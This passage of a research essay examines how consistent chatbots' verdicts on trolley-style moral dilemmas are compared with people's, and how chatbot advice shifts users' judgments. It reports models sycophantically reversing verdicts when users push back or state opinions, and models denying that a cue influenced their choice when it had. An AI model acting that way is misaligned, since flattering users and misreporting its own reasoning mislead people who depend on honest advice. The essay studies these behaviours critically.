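Asking "Are you sure?" had little effect, adding about two or three percentage points to the flip rate on average. Stating the opposite opinion added 12 or 13 points, but the models differed greatly. The table compares "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong" (or "acceptable", if the model had said "wrong") with "I don't think your answer is right."

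| Model | Opposite opinion | Disagreement without an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Claude Opus 5's answers did not measurably change after either sentence. GPT-6 Astra changed its first answer in 2 of 24,000 trials, both times after "Are you sure?" At least on these questions, some recent models almost never change their answers in response to plain pushback.

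If the other models were treating the user's opinion as evidence, a more confident opinion should have had more effect. That was true of Claude Sonnet 5. But a hesitant opinion moved Claude Haiku 4.5 by 36 points and one stated with certainty moved it by only 11, while GPT-5 mini moved most when the user was fairly confident. These two results are hard to explain if the models were weighing the user's opinion reasonably.

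The effect was much larger on close cases than the averages suggest. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 17.5 points on accounts where all 21 of its preliminary replies had agreed, but by 91.7 points on the ten accounts where at least four had differed from the majority. Pushback might therefore easily overturn a close verdict on a sacrificial dilemma, as a change of format can.

Experiments without a control can greatly overstate sycophancy. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) planted verdicts in the conversation and had the user reply with a neutral remark about looking at the question again. A partly trained version of OLMo-3 7B abandoned 46% of the planted verdicts after this remark. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which, coincidentally, 46% of classifications changed after "Are you sure?" That experiment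 covered ten models and seven tasks but had no matched control, so its figure is not comparable to Huang and Zhang's two or three points.

Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, had users dispute 13 models' judgments of whether images showed wrongdoing. GPT-4o changed its answer on 2.5% of the images in one collection and 8.7% in another. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, had the highest rate, 73%. It had first judged that share of the images not morally wrong, but after the user disagreed it called every image wrong, including those where the user had disputed a "wrong" verdict. Its rate therefore reflects giving the same answer every time more than a willingness to agree with the user.

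### Personas, preferences and stored memory

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a sacrificial dilemma. The researchers asked five models which of two groups to save from death. Each group had one to ten people, and the groups differed in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness. The researchers added a cue favouring one group, then the same cue favouring the other. Some cues stated the user's preference ("I personally would prefer to save" one group), while others gave the model a persona as a member of one of the groups.

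Across seven types of cue, the choice rate shifted by an average of 15 percentage points. Repeating the original prompts without a cue shifted it by only 1.1 points, so random variation explains very little of the effect. Some choices offered no good reason to prefer either group, so a user's wish could reasonably break the tie. A shift is more troubling when it leads the model to save fewer people, but the average does not distinguish these cases from ties.

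Cues sometimes backfired: 18% of the statistically significant shifts went in the opposite direction to the one intended, rising to 75% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off. A chatbot that reacts against the user's opinion is no more reliable than one that follows it, since the opinion still changes the verdict. Asking the chatbot whether it was influenced is a poor check, because in 78% of the backfiring trials that Blandfort and colleagues followed up, including some from a separate test of stereotypes, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice.

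Reasoning reduced the influence of preferences, emotional appeals and personas by an average of 65% on this task. But when the prompt included three examples in which the smaller group was saved, reasoning more than tripled their influence. The models tended to infer that saving the smaller group was the rule they were supposed to follow.

Stored notes about a user could have a similar influence. Blandfort and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues (2026), who found that user histories and memory-like profiles can make models more likely to agree with users. There seems to be no published test of whether stored memory changes verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas.

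### The order of dilemmas within one chat

The order in which people read dilemmas can affect their judgments. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it is unsettled whether such effects are larger in language models. No published experiment seems to have tested a recent chatbot on the switch and footbridge cases in both orders within a single chat.

Indirect evidence suggests that the order could matter, because a chatbot's earlier verdicts remain in the conversation. The model may continue a pattern in them, as it may with the three examples in Blandfort and colleagues' experiment. Earlier verdicts also make the model less likely to switch verdicts. Huang and Zhang planted in the conversation verdicts that a model had given in only a minority of its own replies. Asked afresh, the models would have given the other verdict 79% of the time, but after the planted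 verdict they switched only about 42% of the time. Repeating a question in the same chat will therefore usually make a chatbot look more reliable than resampling would.

A chatbot might have a good reason to connect two dilemmas. If it approves of pulling the lever because that saves more lives, the same reason supports the push in the footbridge case. But it can make this comparison in either order, so once it has considered both cases, its verdicts should be the same whichever came first. A researcher could test this by running 100 chats in each order and asking for verdicts on both cases at the end of each chat. If the share of yes verdicts on the footbridge case differed by 20 percentage points between the orders, that would be nearly three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance.

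### Long conversations and fresh chats

Most experiments on sacrificial dilemmas start a new conversation for every question, so they test only how the chatbot answers a user who has said nothing else. But many users ask a moral question after a long discussion.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested longer exchanges by having pairs of models debate 30 moral dilemmas and 30 questions about whether to comply with a potentially unsafe request. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When the other model used information to persuade it, GPT-5's figure rose to 72.7%. In the persuasion experiments, most of the change in stated positions came in the early rounds.

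These conversations contained arguments, so some of the changes may reflect reasonable changes of mind and others unreliability. The figures also combine moral dilemmas with safety questions and appear to include any changes that resampling alone would have produced. Reading had a smaller effect in a study by Geng and colleagues, though they tested political questions instead of dilemmas. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its positions after reading long texts and 1.7% after doing its own research.

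A simple example shows what a test with fresh chats could miss. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users have had conversations that make it 95% likely to approve of the push, and the other half have had conversations that make it 5% likely. If a user regenerates the reply from the same point in the conversation, the two verdicts will agree with probability:

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

The chatbot will seem fairly reliable to each user. But two users chosen at random will get the same verdict only half the time, because half of these pairs come from opposite groups. Resampling in fresh chats cannot detect this disagreement, since it leaves out the conversations that cause it.

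## How stable people's own verdicts are

The natural standard for judging a chatbot's flip rate is how often people change their own verdicts. Psychologists have used sacrificial dilemmas in many experiments but have rarely given the same people the same dilemmas twice. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) found only one earlier study that had directly addressed how stable people's verdicts are.

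### Six dilemmas, one week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. One was the footbridge case. Another, Gas, closely resembles the switch case because pushing a switch diverts poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. Participants rated each act from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 labelled "Neither".

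Any change in rating counted as a shift. A shift across the midpoint was a reversal, a shift to the midpoint was a rejection, and a shift from the midpoint was an adoption.

| Dilemma | r | Shifts | Reversals | Adoptions | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark (lure it from five swimmers to one) | 0.62 | 55% | 16% | 5% | 6% |
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% | 7% | 8% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% | 6% | 6% |
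| Transplant (kill a patient for the organs) | 0.61 | 30% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Expedition (kill one hostage to free the rest) | 0.66 | 55% | 16% | 7% | 6% |
| Baby (smother it so that soldiers don't find the group) | 0.74 | 51% | 12% | 9% | 5% |
| Overall | 0.66 | 49% | 14% | 6% | 5% |

Nearly half of the ratings changed, but about half of those changes stayed on the same side of the scale, mostly moving by a single point. Reversals are more serious. They averaged 3.6 points, so a typical one was closer to a move from 6 to 2 than from 5 to 3. Reversals, adoptions and rejections together made up 25% of the answers, which moved between yes, no and neither within about a week.

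The reversals were spread across many participants rather than confined to a few erratic ones. Of the participants, 46% never reversed a rating, 33% reversed one, 16% reversed two and 5% reversed more. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, the figures would be similar, at 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%.

### Changes of mind with and without reasons

A reversal isn't a fault if the person has thought of a better argument in the meantime. To find out how often that had happened, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third session after another week. This time 12% of the ratings reversed, and the correlation with ratings from the previous session was 0.74.

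Someone who changes a verdict for a good reason should usually stick to the new one, but participants who had reversed a rating between the first two sessions had almost five times the odds of reversing again between the second and third. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the changes did not generally persist.

The odds ratio doesn't quite show that. Combined with the overall reversal rates, it implies that very roughly a third of the earlier reversals were followed by another, so many may have lasted. If a person's verdict were a random draw each week, with a fixed probability of yes, then after two opposite verdicts the third would differ from the second half the time, whatever that probability was, or slightly less often if the person sometimes answered "Neither". If reversals were lasting changes of mind, the rate should be low. A third lies between these rates, which suggests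 a mixture of random variation and lasting changes.

The participants' own reports suggest more clearly that people changed their verdicts without reasons. About 16% said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about at least one. These people accounted for 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions, only slightly more than their share of the sample. Scores for open-minded thinking did not predict who would reverse, and two other measures of reflectiveness predicted it only weakly, in opposite directions. This evidence is inconclusive because people often misreport why they changed a judgment, and one of the questionnaires had poor internal consistency.

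### What a correlation of 0.66 is worth

Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, had 122 adults answer yes or no to five sacrificial dilemmas and answer them again at least eight days later. They reported a correlation of 0.66 and interpreted it as strong consistency.

The matching correlations in the two studies are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because they were calculated differently. Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's answers over the five dilemmas before calculating a correlation. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated a correlation for each dilemma and then averaged the six correlations. Averaging answers cancels some of their random variation, so the same correlation from a single dilemma indicates more stable answers.

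A reliability of 0.66 is just below 0.70, which psychologists often treat as the lowest acceptable value, but that threshold has a weak basis. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, traced it to a 1978 textbook by the psychometrician Jum Nunnally, who accepted 0.70 only for the early stages of research, to save time and effort. He recommended 0.80 for basic research and at least 0.90, preferably 0.95, for important decisions about individuals. Lance and colleagues found that only four of 40 then-recent articles citing Nunnally for the 0.70 rule applied it to early research or the development of a new scale.

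Even a high coefficient doesn't show how precisely a test measures one person. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) recommends the standard error of measurement for that purpose, which is:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

At a reliability of 0.90, the measurement error is 32% of the spread between people's ratings. At 0.66 it is 58%, so a single rating gives only a rough idea of where a person stands relative to others.

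People's verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas seem to be about as stable as their other moral judgments. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compared the dilemmas with the items of two general questionnaires about morality and found similar stability on three measures.

### Why 0.66 is not comparable to a chatbot's agreement rate

A correlation of 0.66 does not mean that people repeat 66% of their verdicts. For a yes-or-no question that the same share of people answer yes both times, the correlation is:

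r = 1 − (how often a person disagrees with their own earlier answer ÷ how often two different people disagree)

Suppose 14% of people reverse their verdict when asked again. If the group is evenly split, two people chosen at random disagree 50% of the time, and the test-retest correlation r is 1 − 0.14/0.50, or 0.72. If 90% of the group say yes, two random people disagree only 18% of the time, and r falls to 0.22, even though people repeat their verdicts equally often in both groups.

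The table of dilemmas also shows that fewer reversals don't always mean a higher correlation. Transplant had the fewest reversals of the six, but its correlation was below average, probably because most people gave similar answers, which left little variation to correlate. Twice as many people reversed their ratings on Expedition, yet its correlation was higher.

The formula gives no useful result for a single model. If a researcher paired 1,000 replies from one session with 1,000 from another, as if each pair came from a different person, the correlation would be close to zero even if the model said yes 99% of the time.

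How often people's ratings cross the midpoint is more comparable to how often a model's verdict flips on resampling. To make the two measures as similar as possible, the next table excludes the models' non-answers and any pair of human ratings in which exactly one was "Neither". The human figures are lower bounds, because people who answered "Neither" both times remain in the total.

| Respondent | Dilemma | Opposite verdict when asked again |
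|---|---|---|
| People | all six | at least 16% |
| People | Gas | at least 24% |
| People | footbridge case | at least 11% |
| GPT-4o | switch case | 49% |
| GPT-4o | footbridge case | 0% |
| o1-mini | switch case | 0% |
| o1-mini | footbridge case | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 other dilemmas | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | the same 20 | 1% |

By this measure, chatbots' verdicts range from much more stable than people's to much less stable, depending on the model and the dilemma. GPT-5.6 Luna's stability is close to the human average, though it was measured on different dilemmas.

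The comparison is still rough. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong removed participants who failed an attention check, which should make people look more stable, but no one filters a model's replies this way. People's moods or opinions could also change during the week between tests. There was no such gap for GPT-4o and o1-mini, because each set of replies came from repeated requests within one study.

### Disagreement between people and within one respondent

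A survey could produce the same 40/30 split between yes and no as GPT-4o did on the switch case, even if no participant ever changed their answer. Researchers have to ask the same people again to tell whether they disagree with each other or individually give inconsistent answers.

Real surveys contain both kinds of disagreement. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured them by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of its two studies, 52 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details rearranged to make the repeats harder to recognise.

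One choice was between a patient who would gain 10 years of life and had waited five years, and another who would gain 20 years and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight, working hours and dependants. The first patient received 53% of all choices and the second 47%, so two people chosen at random would agree about half the time. Yet the average participant chose the same patient in 86% of their own answers.

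That 86% is the share of answers that matched the person's more common choice. The chance that two of a person's answers match is lower. Someone who divides their answers 86 to 14 gives the same answer on two random occasions 76% of the time. Some participants always gave the same answer and others split almost evenly, and allowing for that variation raises the average to about 80%. People therefore disagreed with themselves about 20% of the time, compared with about 50% of the time with one another. Under the formula above, those rates give a correlation of 0.60, similar to the results for sacrificial dilemmas.

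People were at least 99% stable on three choices designed to be easy. Their answers changed mostly when they gave the two patients similar priority, much as chatbots flip most often when yes and no are nearly tied. Participants also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste probably doesn't explain the changes.

Another analysis by Boerstler and colleagues makes people look less distinct from one another. They fitted a model to each participant's choices in each session and used it to predict every possible choice between two patients. The predictions matched 80% of the time for two sessions of the same person, compared with 73% for different people. But many of these choices were easy ones on which almost everybody agrees. The within-person models also contained more error, because each used data from one session while each between-person model used data from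 all the sessions. Even simulated participants who followed a fixed rule agreed with themselves only 89% of the time.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 404 people, found a similar amount of instability. Participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated choice about who should get a kidney 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some people seemed to simplify their decisions over the sessions by relying more on the detail they cared about most. Others changed the weight they gave to several details from one session to the next. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone cannot show whether such a change is a considered revision or the result of fatigue.

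Disagreement within one respondent is harder to resolve than disagreement between two. If two advisers disagree, a person may have reason to think one is better informed. But when one respondent gives opposite verdicts on the same case, at least one verdict is wrong, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong observe, and there is usually no independent way to tell which to trust.

### Order and wording effects in people and philosophers

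People's verdicts also depend on how and when a researcher asks for them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated the switch case and a case like the footbridge case, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

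Participants gave diverting the runaway vehicle an average rating of 3.2 when they judged that case first and 4.2 when they judged it second, a shift from slightly good to slightly bad. The average rating for pushing somebody into its path changed much less, from 5.5 when judged first to 5.2 when judged second. Of the participants who judged the push first, 45% gave the two acts the same rating, compared with 24% of those who judged the diversion first.

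The effect was not measurably smaller among people who had philosophical training, expertise in these problems, or a stable opinion before the experiment, or among those told to reflect for at least 15 seconds and consider variants of the case. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share giving both acts the same rating rose from 26% to 56% when the switch case came second. There were only 99 specialists, so this does not show that they were more susceptible than other philosophers, but there is no sign that they were less susceptible.

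The same participants chose between two responses to a disaster that would otherwise kill hundreds of people. One would save a fixed number for certain, and the other was a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. 79% of philosophers preferred the gamble when the question described how many would die, but only 32% did when it described how many would be saved. One defence is that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the two descriptions different. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts should then have shown a smaller effect, since they would know the numbers were meant to be exact.

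The answer format can also change people's verdicts. In Landy, Lemli and colleagues' *Moral preference reversals* (2024), people who rated acts separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. When they saw both acts side by side, they thought the indirect killing was worse.

The order effect on the trolley cases and the philosophers' preference for the gamble come from comparisons between groups, so they do not show how many individuals would change their answers. If 60% of one group say yes and 40% of another do, the wording might change the verdicts of 20% of people, all in one direction, or of 60%, with 40% moving one way and 20% the other. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore tested the same people under different framings, and the results strengthened their case that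 some moral judgments are unreliable. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found that framing effects were not always large and sometimes did not appear.

### Are chatbots no worse than people?

People contradict themselves too, and philosophers are as vulnerable to the order of questions as anyone else. Comparing chatbots with people favours some models but not others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated its readable verdicts more consistently than people do. But GPT-4o on the switch case and o1-mini on the footbridge case reversed their verdicts far more often than people did on the most similar dilemmas.

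A human adviser who remembers saying no last week can stand by that answer or explain what has changed, which a chatbot usually cannot do in a new chat. But memory also makes people's verdicts look more stable in a retest than they are. Although Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between the first two sessions to make the dilemmas harder to recognise, participants could still remember their earlier answers.

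A user can also ask a person to explain a change of mind, whereas a chatbot will give reasons for either verdict on request. This advantage may be modest, because few of the reversals came from participants who reported changing their minds.

The larger difference between people and models is that one model advises very many users, so a change in it can alter the advice they all receive at the same time. None of them would see the change from their own single reply. If 1,000 people each had a 14% chance of reversing their verdict, independently and equally often in either direction, most of the changes would cancel out and the share saying yes would typically move by only about one percentage point. By contrast, GPT-4o's share of yes answers on the switch case fell by 16 points in nine days.

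People's own consistency is also a low standard for a measurement. Some psychologists have used a single sacrificial dilemma to classify a person as utilitarian or deontological. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculate that about one participant in seven would get the opposite label a week later, and they consider that much error unacceptable.

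## What contradictory chatbot advice does to users' judgments

People who reverse some of their own verdicts within a week may be easy to sway, and a chatbot that sometimes argues for the sacrifice and sometimes against it could sway them either way. Krügel and colleagues tested this in December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The experiment of December 2022

On 14 December the researchers asked ChatGPT several versions of one question, including "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?" Some answers argued for the sacrifice and some against it, and the researchers kept three of each.

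A week later, the researchers recruited 1,851 US residents online. Each participant read a screenshot of one of the six answers and then judged either the switch case or the footbridge case. The researchers told half the participants that the advice came from ChatGPT, a chatbot that uses deep learning to talk like a human, and the other half that it came from a moral adviser. They randomly assigned participants to 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two named sources and three texts for each direction. They analysed the 767 participants who could later identify both the source and the direction of the advice.

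In the footbridge case, the advice changed which judgment the majority held. When ChatGPT was the named source, 63% of those who read advice for the sacrifice thought pushing was right, compared with 25% of those who read advice against it. When the source was a moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. The z values for these differences are 5.37 and 9.94, and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

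The effect was smaller in the switch case but still clear, with z values of 3.76 for ChatGPT and 3.74 for the moral adviser. The eight combinations of dilemma, direction and source averaged 96 participants each, so a z of about 3.7 implies a difference of very roughly 25 percentage points.

Krügel and colleagues conclude that naming ChatGPT as the source made almost no difference. The results for the switch case fit that conclusion (z = 0.49). In the footbridge case, the advice had an effect of 38 points when it was attributed to ChatGPT and 55 points when it was not, a difference that just missed statistical significance (z = −1.93, p = 0.054). Knowing that the adviser was a chatbot may have weakened the effect, but most of it remained.

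### Whether users notice the influence

Krügel and colleagues also asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said yes. Only 67% thought the same of the other participants, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. The researchers conclude that users underestimate ChatGPT's influence on them.

The 80% figure alone does not establish this. In the footbridge case with ChatGPT's advice, the gap between 63% and 25% means that the verdict depended on the direction of the advice for at least 38% of people. But each participant read advice in only one direction, so the advice must have changed the verdicts of at least half that share, or 19%, averaged over the two groups. This is close to the 20% of all participants who said they would have judged differently, so people could have been right about how often advice changed their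 minds.

The better evidence comes from the judgments participants said they would have made without advice. If people could discount the influence correctly, these judgments would not depend on which advice they had read. They still differed with the direction of the advice in both dilemmas and for both sources (p < 0.01 each time). The effect shrank significantly in only one of the four comparisons, the footbridge case with the moral adviser. Many of the people who said they would have judged differently were therefore probably not the ones the advice had swayed.

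This shows that participants as a group could not work out what they would have judged without the advice. Because nobody recorded a judgment before reading the advice, this does not show which individuals were mistaken.

### How far the design supports the conclusions

The experiment shows that ChatGPT contradicted itself, but not how often. Krügel and colleagues do not report how many answers they collected, and they chose the even split of three for and three against. In an earlier version of the paper, *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl wrote that the first answer favoured the sacrifice and that, when they rephrased the question, later answers argued "randomly" for or against it. Pablo Haya, a computational linguist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023), likewise called the advice essentially random for practical purposes. But ChatGPT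 could change its answer when the question is reworded and still answer each wording consistently. The finding that the advice influenced people does not depend on how often ChatGPT contradicts itself, but without that rate we cannot tell how many real users would have received opposite advice.

A more serious problem is that the study excluded 59% of the participants. The researchers had registered this rule in advance, so they did not choose it to improve the result, but they applied it after participants had read the advice and given their judgments. Someone who rejected the advice might misremember it as agreeing with them, fail the recall question and be excluded. The remaining participants would then seem more likely to follow the advice than the original sample was. People who read carefully may also respond more strongly to what they read.

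The researchers' follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, used the same rule, and the direction of the advice may have affected who passed. Of the 1,269 participants who remained, 681 had read advice to push and 588 had read advice not to. If random assignment had put equal numbers in the two groups, an imbalance this large would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred experiments.

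If ChatGPT's advice had no effect on the excluded 59%, its 38-point effect in the footbridge case would fall to about 16 points across the whole sample. The advice would still matter, but it would no longer produce a majority for pushing in one group and a large majority against it in the other.

The experiment also had no group without advice, so it measures the difference between the two kinds of advice but not the effect of each. Awad and colleagues' international survey found that 51% would push. If that were the right baseline, ChatGPT's advice against pushing would have lowered the share by 26 points, and its advice for pushing would have raised it by 12. If the baseline were 25%, the advice against pushing would have had no effect.

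Participants read a transcript of somebody else's short exchange with the chatbot. They could not object, ask for the opposing argument or repeat the question, any of which might have weakened the chatbot's influence. But they also had no relationship with the chatbot and had not chosen to consult it, so a real conversation might have influenced them more. No participant saw two contradictory answers, so the experiment shows how people respond to an inconsistent adviser when they have no sign of the inconsistency.

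### Decisions that advice did not change

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, supplied the missing baseline in two studies of Japanese participants. In the first, 111 people answered without advice. In the second, 1,814 others each received advice on one of four decisions. GPT-4 wrote the advice, which Ikeda attributed to either ChatGPT or a human expert.

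| Decision | Choice without advice | Advice that changed choices | Advice with little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch case | 50.5% approved of the lever | for and against | none |
| Footbridge case | 22.5% approved of the push | none | for and against |
| 90,000 yen now or 100,000 yen in a year | 50.5% took the money now | expert advice either way, ChatGPT's advice to wait | ChatGPT's advice to take the money now |
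| Male surgeon with 20 years' experience or female surgeon with 30 | 21.6% chose the man | for the man | for the woman |

The baseline is imperfect because its participants came from a separate, earlier survey and answered all four kinds of question. Its figures also have margins of error of up to nine percentage points. But the footbridge result does not depend on the baseline, since the groups that read advice for and against pushing did not differ detectably from each other either (p = 0.31 across all five groups).

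Ikeda's footbridge result directly conflicts with that of Krügel and colleagues, whose advice had its largest effect in that case. Ikeda suggests that reasoned advice may not change judgments driven by negative emotion, or that Japanese participants may be harder to persuade on such matters. The advice texts also differed. Ikeda analysed everyone, with no recall filter, which would dilute any effect, but even the diluted effect of 16 points calculated above would probably have been detectable with about 113 people in each group.

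In *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) found a third pattern across nine sacrificial dilemmas. Advice against the sacrifice reliably increased the number of people who rejected it, while advice for the sacrifice had little effect. Advice again had similar effects whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human. The three sets of experiments show that chatbot advice can change verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas, but they do not support a general rule about how much, in which direction, or on which dilemmas.

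Andreas Ostermaier, a researcher on the first experiment, suspected that advice has more influence on people who are unsure what to do (Jørgensen, 2023, *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?*). Ikeda's trolley results fit that idea, because the advice changed opinions where people had been evenly split but not where most already agreed. His data on individuals fit it too, since people who scored high on a questionnaire about fear of making wrong decisions were more likely to report that advice had changed their choice. Trust in AI made no difference. However, Ikeda identified changed choices by asking people what they would have chosen without the advice, a kind of self-report that Krügel and colleagues had found unreliable.

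### Advice with and without an argument

A chatbot can argue for either verdict, and its arguments might explain its influence. Krügel and colleagues tested this in May 2023 using only the footbridge case. They took one of the earlier answers for the sacrifice and one against it, and made a second version of each that kept the recommendation but removed the arguments. The table compares the share of participants in each experiment who thought pushing was right.

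| Experiment | Named source | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | moral adviser | yes | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| December 2022 | ChatGPT | yes | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| May 2023 | moral adviser | yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| May 2023 | ChatGPT | yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| May 2023 | moral adviser | no | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| May 2023 | ChatGPT | no | 77% | 23% | 54 |

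Removing the argument made no statistically significant difference. Averaged over the two sources, advice with an argument had an effect 6.5 points smaller than advice without one, with a 95% interval from about 16 points smaller to 3 points larger. This interval makes it unlikely that the arguments added much to the advice's influence, at least among people who passed the recall questions.

The table also suggests that naming ChatGPT as the source reduces the advice's influence somewhat. The gap is smaller for ChatGPT in all three comparisons, by 17, 14 and 5 points, and the weighted average is about 11 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 19. The researchers found no significant differences between sources in the second experiment, but they tested each direction of advice separately.

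The researchers propose that advice offers an easy way out of a difficult choice, and that people afterwards find reasons for following it. Among participants who followed advice that included an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral adviser (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6), although the text was the same. Participants also gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the moral adviser. The researchers think people made up for ChatGPT's lack of authority by exaggerating the quality of the advice.

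A simpler explanation is that people may need more convincing to follow a chatbot, so those who do follow it are the ones who found its advice especially plausible. Random assignment does not rule this out, because the comparison includes only followers. Among all participants who received an argument, the difference in plausibility was much smaller, at 3.95 against 3.76. The later version of the paper, *Justification optional*, suggests only that advice "might" offer an easy escape.

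### Live conversations with newer models

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) had participants exchange messages with GPT-4o, which they presented as an experimental system called AdviceAI. The dilemmas were everyday choices, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 when a stranger offers $300. Participants judged a dilemma, asked AdviceAI about other problems, and then judged the dilemma again after reading AdviceAI's advice on it. The researchers had generated this advice beforehand, so only the earlier exchanges were live.

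In one experiment with 490 participants, researchers instructed the model to give half of them useless answers in the earlier exchanges. It told one person who asked about lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated this version −33 and the good version +38. Yet the final advice influenced both groups about equally. Selfish advice produced judgments about 24 points more selfish than altruistic advice did, and the adviser's poor record is unlikely to have reduced this difference by more than about 5 points.

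Another experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for the selfish option. Good reasons worked no better than a bare recommendation, as in the footbridge experiment. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and resent a low price, moved people's answers about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept a recommendation if nothing about it looks obviously wrong. Contradictory advice on a sacrificial dilemma would easily meet that condition, because each answer sounds sensible on its own.

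People are more sceptical of AI advisers when asked about them directly. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports four studies, with more than 2,600 participants, in which people trusted AI advisers less than human ones. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found that participants agreed less with judgments they believed an AI model had made, whatever the true source. But participants had to guess the source, and some may have attributed judgments to AI because they disagreed with them. Experiments that assign the source label at random are better evidence on whether the label affects people's judgments, and they find at most a modest effect.

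Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether a chatbot's influence on moral judgments lasts. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one instructed to argue from deontological principles and the other from utilitarian ones. In the first study, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that.

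Harming somebody led to a better overall outcome in half of the dilemmas but not in the other half. The researchers compared the two halves to estimate separate scores for rejecting harm (the deontological score) and for favouring the better outcome (the utilitarian score). The groups started with similar scores. Straight after the conversations, they differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score, both in the direction of their chatbot's advice. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

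Lyu and colleagues take this as evidence that people had internalised the chatbots' principles. But the follow-up reused the 20 dilemmas, so participants may have remembered particular answers. New dilemmas would have been a better test. A second study with 274 people included a group without a chatbot and confirmed the immediate effect. It also linked the deontological chatbot to lower support for 11 proposed policies, from mandatory vaccination to the death penalty. The evidence for that link is weaker than the evidence for the shift in scores, because it relies on a statistical model of how people's moral inclinations affected their political views.

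In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied judgments of everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong discussed four cases with a chatbot for five minutes each. The chatbot, based on ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, argued for leniency when a person's first rating was above the middle of a nine-point scale and for strictness when it was below. Among the 47 people who returned, ratings in the leniency condition fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later. In a smaller group, ratings in the strictness condition rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7.

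Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people are asked again, even without any persuasion, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. Teng and colleagues report that they ruled this out with further analyses. They also conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them, because they rated the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one as equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since a person can notice persuasion without disliking it.

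These experiments show that chatbots can influence people in conversation and that the effect can last at least two weeks. But in each experiment, the researchers told the chatbot which side to take or supplied the advice themselves. No published experiment seems to have had users ask an unmodified chatbot about a sacrificial dilemma, receive its verdict, and then make their own judgment.

### Chance, phrasing and the consistent adviser

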